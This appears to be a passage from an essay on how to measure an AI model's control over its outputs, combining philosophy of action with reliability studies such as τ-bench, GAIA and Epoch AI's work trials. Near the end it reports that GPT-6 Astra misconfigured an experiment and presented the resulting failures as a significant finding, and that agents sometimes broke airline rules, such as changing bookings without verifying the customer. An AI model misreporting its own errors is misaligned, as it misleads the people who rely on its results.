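Changing only the seed resembles a test of narrow control, because nothing outside the model changes. PC requires us to keep the plan fixed, which is easier to do with a model than with a person. We can never be sure that a dart player has exactly the same intention on two throws. When a model finishes reading a prompt, no token has yet been sampled, so the activations and any plan they represent at that point are the same whatever the seed. But many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and if a model settles on an approach in that reasoning, different seeds may lead to different plans. GC, which fixes only the goal, is then the safer measure.

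We have to vary the seed in the test. With the seed and everything else fixed, the model should write the same text every time, so its success rate would be either 0 or 100 per cent. We would learn as little from that as from holding the internal state of Bob's dart machine fixed. A temperature of zero causes the same problem, because ten seeds then produce ten copies of one text.

Changing the context is more like a test of wide control. Our request might open a conversation, or it might follow twenty pages of a legal contract or a series of 300-word replies. The choice of contexts should depend on how people will use the model. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a model that will mostly judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are favourable. A test of that model should contain a high proportion of such reviews.

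Some contexts need separate treatment because they can change the model's plan or its abilities. An earlier instruction might tell the model to keep every reply under 30 words. If it then writes 28 words about tides, it may have carried out a different plan perfectly. Other contexts add to the model's abilities, for example by giving it a word-counting tool, so we should report results with and without the tool separately.

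### Rewording the request

The prompt also comes from outside the model, but unlike the rest of the surroundings, it sets the task. "Write exactly 50 words about tides" and "Write a text about tides that is exactly 50 words long" set the same task. "Keep it to 50 words" sets only a maximum, so a 43-word text would meet it and shouldn't be scored as a failure.

Harding and Sharadin separate a query from the input that contains it. In an addition task, the query might be the numbers 23 and 34, and the input might be "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" They use the term "prompting strategy" for a procedure that turns queries into inputs, and treat it as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting vases. In our test, the query is the topic and the length, and rewording the prompt should change only the input.

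We could ask several people to check that our wordings are equivalent before anyone sees the results, but a model might still form a different plan from a wording that people find equivalent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a child who fails a test of whether she understands false beliefs, only because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model that fails on one wording may have misread the request, or may have understood it and carried it out badly. If the lengths of its texts cluster tightly around 40 words, the model probably has a different goal. If they scatter widely around 50, it probably has the right goal but poor control.

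Some wordings keep the goal but suggest a better way to reach it, such as numbering each word while writing. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which can get a model to attempt the right task, from asking it to reason step by step, which makes it more likely to succeed once it does. An instruction to number the words changes the plan, so we shouldn't pool those runs with the others when we calculate PC. We can still include them under GC, which lets the plan vary.

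### Is sampling noise like Sol's keyboard?

If a model fails only because the sampling routine drew an unlikely token, it is unclear whether the failure counts against the model's control. The case of Sol, whose keys sometimes fail at random, seems similar. Mele uses it to distinguish complete control, which Sol lacks, from direct control. Sol can still have direct control over pressing a key, because he doesn't have to control that by controlling something else. Shepherd thinks nobody has complete control even over walking or saying a familiar word.

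On this comparison, the network chooses a key by computing scores, and the sampling routine sometimes gets in the way. Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary in the same place. They identify a model with the function that turns tokens into scores, and count the temperature, the sampling procedure and the seed as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention. Under their rule, anything that stays the same in every evaluation of a model can count as part of it. If a company always ran its model at the same temperature, we could treat the temperature as part of the model, but not the seed.

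Unlike Sol, who can't improve his chances by pressing harder, a model can make a mistaken draw less likely by giving the right token a higher score. The amount of noise therefore depends partly on the model. If the top token in the toy vocabulary scored 5 instead of 2, with the others still at 1 and 0, its probability at a temperature of 1 would be about 0.98 instead of 0.67.

A model can also compensate for a token it didn't plan. Suppose a text takes 60 tokens, and each has a 0.99 probability of coming out as planned. If a single stray token ruined the text, the model would succeed only about 55 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 60). But if an unplanned "very" turns up halfway through, the model can leave out a later word to make up for it. An archer who could steer her arrow after a gust of wind would have more control than one who couldn't, and the same seems true of a model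 that can correct for stray tokens.

We can therefore treat the seed as a circumstance and still count success across seeds towards the model's control. The random draws happen inside the agent if we attribute plans to a single conversation, as seems best, and outside it if we attribute them to the network, but the success rate is the same either way. The rate would change with the temperature, so we have to report the temperature we used.

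### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed across queries when it tried. "Trying" is their shorthand for producing output that is best explained as directed at the task, and they don't assume that models are agents.

They include trying because reliable success isn't enough. Their example is Kevin, who correctly sorts a collection of vases into genuine Ming vases and forgeries. He may have memorised every label, or he may be sorting by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn. Either way, his results don't show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model that has been told to output 57 whatever the question is can answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers.

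To test whether a model is trying to do a task, Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input in two ways. The output should change when we change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we change something that doesn't. If a prompt contains "23 + 34" and we replace 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, but a model following an instruction to output 57 will still answer 57. A model following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 may change its answer when we replace "+" with "plus".

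We have to adapt this test for a writing task, because changing only the seed produces a different text. We can compare the texts' lengths instead of their wording. Harding and Sharadin don't think a test of behaviour will always be enough. It can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, so researchers may have to look inside the model.

Harding and Sharadin next discard every output where the model wasn't trying and calculate the success rate from the rest. This resembles Shepherd's requirement that the plan help to cause the behaviour in every circumstance, but it is easy to abuse. Suppose 1,360 of 2,000 texts come within two words of the target, a success rate of 68 per cent. If we decided afterwards that 600 of the longest texts weren't real attempts, the rate would rise to 97 per cent. Harding and Sharadin therefore want researchers to choose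 the test for trying in advance, and are more cautious about a result when few attempts remain.

On one account, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one favourable set of conditions. A model that reliably writes 50 words when the prompt includes an example has that capability, even if it usually fails without one. Two models would then be compared under the conditions that suit each best, because a shared prompt might handicap one of them. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do. But its failures in other conditions also matter to how much control it has, and Shepherd's approach keeps those success rates alongside the best one.

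Defining abilities by what would happen if someone tried also faces a well-known problem, which philosophers call the Lehrer-Chisholm objection. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model trained so well that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. We might want to say that it has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023), a reply to Mandelkern and colleagues, offers a new explanation of why the objection is so powerful. The amended analysis from Mandelkern and colleagues requires that some action be practically available to the agent, and that trying to do it would typically bring about the result. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this analysis. For a language model, they would measure an action's availability by the probability of the texts that count as doing it.

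If we are interested in control, we can answer the objection with Shepherd's notion of voluntary control. An agent has voluntary control over something only if nothing prevents her from forming a plan to do it and nothing compels her to do it. Someone with a phobia of spiders might be able to carry out a plan to pick one up, but unable to form that plan. The model in the example might likewise have control over writing hate speech without having voluntary control over it. We can capture this difference by reporting how often a model tries separately from how often it succeeds when it tries.

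### Fifty words about tides

For the full test, we write 20 wordings of the request, place each in 10 contexts and run every combination with 10 seeds, which gives 2,000 runs. We keep the model version, temperature and available tools fixed. We score each text by three standards: exactly 50 words, within two words of 50, and within five.

We also need to score the answers carefully. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and others on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update. The apparent decline came from a superficial change in how it formatted its answers, which the scoring couldn't handle. We could make a similar mistake by counting "Here is your text" as part of the text. We should also check that the text is about tides, because otherwise the word "tide" repeated 50 times would get full marks.

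Suppose we test two models this way, then repeat all 2,000 runs with targets of 40 and 60 words. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Target | Exact | Within 2 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 words | 16% | 68% | 97% |
| B | 50 words | 11% | 52% | 88% |
| A | 40 words | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| B | 40 words | 12% | 55% | 90% |
| A | 60 words | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| B | 60 words | 10% | 49% | 85% |

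With the original target, model A does better than model B by every standard. But A writes about 50 words whatever number we ask for, so it fails when we change the target. B adjusts its length and does about equally well with each target. B has weak control over the exact length but good control over getting within five words.

Changing the target uses the idea behind Bishop's sensitivity test, but PC doesn't require an agent to succeed with other plans. It does require the plan to help cause the result, and A's results make us doubt that it does. To check, we can ask for a text about tides without mentioning length. If A still writes about 50 words, its success was probably a habit. If it writes 200 words, our request for 50 made a difference. A would then resemble the man who can wiggle his ears in only one way, since it can write a short text on request, but only at one length.

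The new targets also have to be far enough from the old one. Imagine a third model that writes 45 words when we ask for 40, 50 when we ask for 50, and 55 when we ask for 60. It gets within five words each time, although it makes only half of the adjustment we want. If it kept to this pattern, it would write 35 words when we asked for 20, and a miss of 15 words would be easy to notice.

### What an average hides

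Two models with the same average success rate can have very different patterns of success. One might succeed 90 per cent of the time on every prompt, while the other always succeeds on 90 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. If we pick a prompt at random and run it eight times with new seeds, the first model succeeds all eight times in about 43 per cent of cases (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), and the second does so in 90 per cent.

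If *p* is the success rate on a prompt and the *k* tries are independent, the two probabilities we need are

P(all *k* succeed) = p^k

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

We have to apply these formulas to each prompt before we average, because averaging first would give both models 43 per cent. The second formula reverses the models' order because the first model is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries on any prompt, whereas the second still fails all eight tries on a tenth of them. Even a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on every prompt would succeed at least once in eight tries 99.9 per cent of the time.

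*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the average success rate on a single try and "capability" for the chance of at least one success in several tries. The second measure is useful if a program can count the words and discard texts of the wrong length. But it is weak evidence of control, since even Frankie would eventually hit a home run if he kept swinging. If every text goes straight to a reader, we need to know the model's accuracy.

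*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates both kinds of figure with a model that gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. The "ceiling" is the share of tasks it solves at least once, and the "floor" is the share it solves every time. At first, the model solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth, so its floor, ceiling and average are all 90 per cent. If it later solves only six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, all three figures fall to 60. If it instead still solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, its ceiling stays at 90 and its floor falls to 0. Its average would also be 60 if it succeeded on 24 of the 40 attempts, so we couldn't tell from the average whether it had lost the ability to do some tasks or become unreliable at nearly all of them.

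For the tides test, we should therefore report a success rate for each wording and context, along with how often all ten seeds succeed. A separate rate for seed 3 across different prompts would make no sense. The same random numbers can select quite different words when the probabilities change, so runs that share a seed across prompts have nothing important in common.

### Chance and habit

We also need to know how often the model would succeed without any control. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and gives every token an equal chance. It could produce any text a language model produces, so it might occasionally write 50 good words about tides. They conclude that a possible or occasional success isn't enough for a system to have a capability.

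UNIFORM, however, is a very low standard, because it would hardly ever write a sensible sentence and almost any language model would beat it. A better baseline for our test is the same model with no length target in the prompt. If 3 per cent of its texts then come within five words of 50, a rate of 88 per cent with the target is impressive. If 97 per cent do, as we might find with model A, a rate of 97 per cent with the target shows no control over length.

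In tests with a fixed set of answers, we have to allow for lucky guesses. *Position* (2025) describes a model from educational testing that treats each skill as something a person has or lacks. The question "3 + 4 − 1", for example, requires addition and subtraction. For question *i*, the probability of a correct answer is

1 − s_i, if the person has all the skills the question requires

g_i, if she doesn't

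Here *s_i* is the chance of a slip and *g_i* is the chance of a correct guess. Suppose that every question has four options, so *g* is 0.25, and that *s* is 0.05. A score of 60 per cent then suggests that the person has the skills for only half the questions, because half of 95 per cent plus half of 25 per cent is 60 per cent.

Repeating each question four times would make it easier to separate skill from luck if each guess were independent. Someone with the skills would get all four right about 81 per cent of the time, and someone guessing only 0.4 per cent of the time. But a language model's guesses may not be independent. If it has a strong habit of choosing option B, it will be right every time on a question where B is correct. Changing the seed wouldn't expose this, but changing the order of the options would. *Position* says that theories designed for people need adapting to the different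 ways AI systems introduce uncertainty, and this seems a good example.

### How many runs are enough?

Ten seeds give limited evidence of how reliably a model succeeds with a particular wording and context. Even if it succeeds all ten times, its true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent, because a model with that rate would get ten successes in a row about one time in twenty. If the true rate were 74 per cent for each of the 200 combinations of wording and context in our test, we would expect about ten perfect scores. With eight seeds per combination, the chance of a perfect score at that rate would be about 9 per cent.

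Complete failure can mislead us in the same way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule that if a model fails all *n* tries, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true success rate is about 3/*n*. Even if a model fails all 128 tries, its true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent.

The total of 2,000 runs can also make us overconfident. If all the runs were independent, we would know model A's rate of 68 per cent to within about 2 percentage points. But they share only 20 wordings, and some may be much harder than others. If the success rates for different wordings typically differ from their average by 20 points, our estimate for wordings in general could be off by about 9 points. Running more seeds would barely reduce this error, so we should write more wordings instead. The same applies to contexts. Shepherd's test of whether a set is large enough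 therefore works only if we add new wordings or contexts, not just more seeds.

### Where should we set the threshold?

Neither these calculations nor Shepherd's theory gives the success rate a model needs to have control, so researchers who need a cut-off have to choose one. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* counts a question as within a model's range if its success rate is above a small threshold, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats rates below about 2.3 per cent as effectively zero because that is the limit it gets from 128 tries. With 1,280 tries, the same rule would give about 0.23 per cent. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries could therefore pass or fail depending on which of these cut-offs we used.

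The right threshold also depends on the consequences of success and failure. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, we may be concerned if a model does it in any situation. For an ordinary task, we can base the threshold on what users need. If captions have to fit a box that holds 55 words, model B's rate of 88 per cent within five words of 50 may be good enough, at least if an editor can trim any that are too long. For a competition that accepts only entries of exactly 50 words, model B's rate of 11 per cent would be far too low unless someone counted the words and asked it to try again.

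## How reliable are current models when these things vary?

Tests of AI agents usually run each task once and report the average score, so we learn little about control from them. A few studies repeat the tasks, reword them or disturb the conditions. They are less thorough than the tides test, because each varies only some of the things that matter and hardly any check how the model reached its result. But they give a fair idea of where models are reliable and where they aren't.

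### Asking the same thing twice

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that online services that run models for customers give different answers to identical requests even at a temperature of zero, where the text should be the same each time.

The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose we keep three digits and add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If we start with the 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 100.8, which rounds to 101. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the order depends on how many requests the computer processes together in one batch. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that batch sizes change mainly because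 the number of people using the service changes. SGLang, a program for running models, now offers a mode that avoids the problem by using calculations that don't depend on batch size.

A rounding difference matters only when two tokens have almost the same score, but a single changed token can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers can change significantly with the batch size or the number or version of the processors. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, are affected most, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

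Repeating a request at a temperature of zero is therefore close to a test of narrow control, because something outside the model, the number of other users' requests, changes between runs. But the plan may change slightly too, because rounding, unlike a change of seed, can alter the activations while the model is still reading the prompt. The alteration is tiny, and this research doesn't show whether it ever changes a plan.

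### Five runs of each task

We also need to know how often these differences turn a success into a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in May 2026, as agents that use tools and take many steps. In one test, τ-bench, the agent helps a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the bookings database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. The other test, GAIA, has 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code.

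Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't set it for reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Differences between runs therefore come from rounding in all the models, and also from random sampling in the reasoning models.

Their measure of "outcome consistency" is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

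where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. (An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures were too low.)

Outcome consistency doesn't measure control, because an agent that fails a task every time scores as well as one that solves it every time. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results over both tests, the least accurate of the 15 agents solves only 16.7 per cent of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

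The next table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Same order of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 |
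| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy kept after format changes | 0.894 | 0.919 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. But unlike Shepherd's measures, theirs are designed to be independent of accuracy. If GPT-5.5 reaches the customer's goal in 79.5 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.2 in 60.3 per cent, GPT-5.5 has considerably more control over that goal in these circumstances, even though it is only slightly more consistent.

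The consistency score shows how the failures are distributed across tasks. If GPT-5.5 had the same 79.5 per cent chance of success on every task, five runs of each would give an outcome consistency of about 0.48. Its actual score of 0.829 is much higher, so it must nearly always succeed on some tasks and nearly always fail on others. It is more like the model that always succeeds on 90 per cent of prompts than the one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each prompt.

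GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model reports 62.8 per cent accuracy on GAIA and an overall consistency of 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. The consistency score combines how consistent the model was in its outcomes, the routes it took and the resources it used.

In Shepherd's terms, these accuracy figures measure GC, because the goal stays the same but the agent can form a different plan each time. Five runs also give little evidence about any one task, since an agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each run would pass all five about a third of the time.

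### Did it go the same way?

Shepherd's test of deviance depends on how often each route leads to success, so the most relevant of the twelve measures are the two that compare routes. One compares how often the agent used each kind of action in two runs. The other counts how many actions we would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, and divides that number by the length of the longer sequence.

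Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the refund policy and then issues a refund, but on its next attempt checks the policy first. The first measure gives a perfect score because the agent took the same kinds of action both times. The second measure also takes order into account, and it gives 0.33 because two of the three steps would have to be replaced to make the sequences match. Across the 15 models, the first score was substantially higher than the second. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a limitation in how agents plan.

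For control, varying the route could equally be a strength. An agent that finds one flight full and looks for another has changed its route because it noticed a problem, and Shepherd expects that sort of flexibility. To judge whether a success was deviant, we would need to sort the runs by route and calculate a success rate for each, as we did for the philosopher's steady reach and his tremor. The published scores measure only how alike the runs were, so they would be the same whether the unusual routes nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

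The researchers logged the agents' actions, so someone could do this sorting. But the log records only actions such as looking up a booking, not whether a goal represented in the model's activations produced them in the normal way. Basic deviance would therefore go undetected.

Reading the logs can still reveal some questionable successes. τ-bench scores only the final state of the database, so an agent succeeds if it changes the right booking, even without checking who the customer is. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs and look for broken rules. It found none in 93.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's tasks and 94.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's, though model judges make mistakes too. For all the models, the most common fault was charging or refunding the wrong amount. If following the rules is part of the agent's plan, a broken rule is a failure of content approximation that may not show up in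 the accuracy figure.

### Can the agent tell when it has succeeded?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its answer was right. They compared every success with every failure and calculated how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.567 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.720.

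GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish its successes from its failures, even after it had finished. This makes no difference to control on Shepherd's account, but it matters to Beddor and Pavese, who think an agent in control knows what it is doing. GPT-5.2 presumably didn't know that it was succeeding when it did. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model's report about itself can be wrong, and a question asked afterwards doesn't test what the model knew while it was acting.

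Agents can also be too pessimistic. All 15 were overconfident on τ-bench, but on GAIA Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 consistently succeeded more often than it predicted. It is like Davidson's carbon copier, if we suppose his method is better than he thinks.

### Rewording the request

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues studied how strongly prompt features unrelated to the task, such as formatting, affect language models. Many later studies have treated this sensitivity as a weakness in the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines whether the sensitivity comes partly from how researchers score the answers.

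GPT-4 once seemed to get worse at coding because of how its answers were scored. Rewording a question could cause the same problem if it led a model to write "the second option" when the scoring program accepts only "B".

τ-bench avoids the problem because it checks the database and not the agent's words. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. They divided the accuracy on these versions by the accuracy on the originals, and counted any ratio above 1 as 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.872, so its accuracy fell from 60.3 to about 53 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 1.000, which means that rewording didn't lower its average at all.

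Other models did worse, especially on GAIA. Averaged over the two tests, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, and the agent with the highest score solved only about half the tasks. The researchers suggest that τ-bench is more forgiving because it offers only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead an agent to a completely different web search.

An agent can get a perfect score even if rewording changes which tasks it solves. Suppose it solves tasks 1 to 20 with the original wording and tasks 7 to 26 with the new one. Its accuracy is the same both times, so it scores 1.000, although the result changed on 12 of the 26 tasks. We would need the success rate for each task under each wording to detect these changes.

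It is also doubtful that the plan stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The reworded version states that the tower is in France and names Paris, so the agent has two fewer things to work out. In another, a customer "would like" to leave after 11 in the morning, but the reworded version rules out anything earlier. (This second example comes from a stronger kind of rewording that the main results don't use.) GPT-4o was supposed to preserve the meaning exactly when rewording, but in these cases it only came close. An agent that responds differently to the two versions may be following its instructions well.

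### Broken tools and unfamiliar formats

The researchers also disturbed the agents' surroundings, which tests wide control. They made some tool calls fail, for example with a server timeout message. Most agents did nearly as well as before, and both OpenAI models in the table lost no accuracy on τ-bench.

This result may overstate the agents' ability to recover, because they may have seen very few of the faults. The researchers gave each tool call a 20 per cent chance of a fault. But in their published outline of the program, the program itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5 per cent of the time. If the program worked as outlined, only about 2 per cent of calls ended in a fault that the agent had to deal with.

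The agents saw the changes of format directly. A time might appear as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or a field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber". GPT-5.5 kept 91.9 per cent of its accuracy on τ-bench, so it scored about 73 per cent. This is better evidence of wide control than the result for faults, although the researchers accept that real changes to software can be much more disruptive.

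### When the details arrive late

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models and compared them with single requests that gave all the details at the start. Across six kinds of writing and problem-solving task, the models performed 39 per cent worse on average in the conversations. Their aptitude, roughly what they can do at their best, fell somewhat, but their reliability fell more. Once a model had made a mistake, it usually didn't recover.

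Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse because they and the user have come to understand the task differently, not because the models have lost any ability. A method designed to close this gap significantly reduced the drop in performance for a range of models.

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of customers, and mentions only later that the largest accounts should come first. By then, the model has assumed alphabetical order and built the program around it. If it then produces a perfect alphabetical list, it has carried out its own plan well and would score highly on PC, but badly on GC for the user's goal. So the two papers may both be right, one about how often models reach the user's goal and the other about why they miss it.

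Liu and colleagues' explanation only partly excuses the models' failures. Someone with good control over a goal changes her plan when she learns something new, and a model that keeps its first guess after the user corrects it lacks part of that ability. Perhaps the models don't detect that the new details conflict with their plan, or they detect the conflict but can't revise what they have already written. We could distinguish these possibilities by looking for the old and new goals in a model's activations after each message, as the rhyme experiments did for planned words.

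Both studies also cover only the models of their time, and in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment the largest model was the most likely to restart after going wrong.

### Systematic and random errors

A model that misses its target may miss in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

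error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Suppose we ask two models for 50 words. One always writes 40, and the other writes 40 half the time and 60 the other half. Each misses by 10 words on every attempt, so both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

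As in the tides test, the first model may be pursuing a different goal with very good control, or it may write 40 words out of habit. It may also be aiming for 50 and miscounting the same way each time, like an archer with a bent sight. We can't tell which from its bias alone.

Variance looks more like a lack of control, since the second model's behavior changes between attempts. But the model might form a different plan each time, as reasoning models can, and carry out each one precisely. It would then have good control over its own plans even though it had poor control over our goal.

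Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They took at least 30 samples for most questions. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the seed, so the variance there reflects both.

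Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, though about as accurate.

Longer reasoning may not be what makes a model erratic. A model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong, just as a driver who gets lost takes longer to arrive. When the researchers told the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the problem, we would expect it to rise.

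Larger Qwen3 models made fewer systematic and random errors. Compared with smaller models, their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

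We should be careful about reading error-incoherence as a lack of control, because it measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. For the programming problems, the researchers scored each software test as passed or failed. If a model passes a test 20 per cent of the time, its squared bias is 0.64 and its variance is 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 20 per cent. If it passes 80 per cent of the time, its squared bias falls to 0.04 but its variance is still 0.16, so its error-incoherence rises to 80 per cent even though it succeeds four times as often.

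We can do the same calculation for the two OpenAI models on τ-bench. With pass-or-fail results, the average variance is (1 − C)/4, where *C* is the outcome consistency, and the total error is the failure rate.

| Model | Variance | Failure rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.397 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.043 | 0.205 | 21% |

GPT-5.5 is more accurate and more consistent than GPT-5.2, but it is also more "incoherent", because its systematic errors fell faster than its random ones. Most of its failures are still systematic, meaning that it keeps failing the same tasks. It may be unable to do those tasks, and is not necessarily pursuing a wrong goal. Testing each task only five times slightly understates the variance.

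One of Hägele and colleagues' experiments comes closer to holding the goal fixed. They trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The researchers had chosen the goal themselves and could follow every step. As they made the models larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps. This is a toy problem, but the result is consistent with a model whose plans are better than its control in carrying them out.

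The researchers also tried averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is useful when the answer is a set of probabilities, but much less useful when an agent has already acted, for example by cancelling someone's flight. The lower variance is also a property of the average across runs, so it doesn't show that any single run was better controlled.

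### How close do models come?

Most of these results are pass or fail, but Shepherd's measure also depends on how close the agent came. Length is easy to score this way because we can count the words. *LIFEBench* (2025) scores models by how far their texts deviate from the requested length, over a range of lengths, and tests the effect of the input's language and length. Using a range of targets can expose a model like A in the tides test. The benchmark also examines whether a model still does the original task as the required length grows. To separate PC from GC, we would still need to know whether a model that misses was aiming at the requested length.

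For complex work, we can instead list what a good result has to include and count how many items the model gets right. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this with tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November 2026 results for six models. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of the standard for an employee and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of capability. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

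Measured reliability depends heavily on the standard used. Every model's success rate was zero at the level Epoch expects of its staff, but some did well at a lower level, where two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Shepherd would say that a model can have a good deal of control at one level of content approximation and none at a stricter one. A model with a high average score may also rarely meet all of a task's requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82 per cent of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only about 14 per cent of the time.

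*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that gives a better idea of what went wrong. The leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. They did better at well-defined work such as programming than at work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs never produced an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

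GPT-6 Astra apparently had no trouble carrying out this experiment, but it planned it badly and didn't recognise the result of its own mistake. It is like Shepherd's basketball player Fish, who can perform any move he chooses but chooses the wrong ones. On Shepherd's account, that is a lack of skill, even if the model's control over each step was excellent. Models showed similar weaknesses in the November round, where they tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

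Epoch's grading covers a wider range of goals than the other tests, so it is the best evidence here about the breadth of a model's skill. It is weaker evidence about depth, because an average over requirements doesn't show how the score would change with different wording or unfamiliar tools. Epoch also changes its list of tasks as models improve. It dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to track what AI still can't do, but under Shepherd's measure of breadth, the chart would still count as a success.
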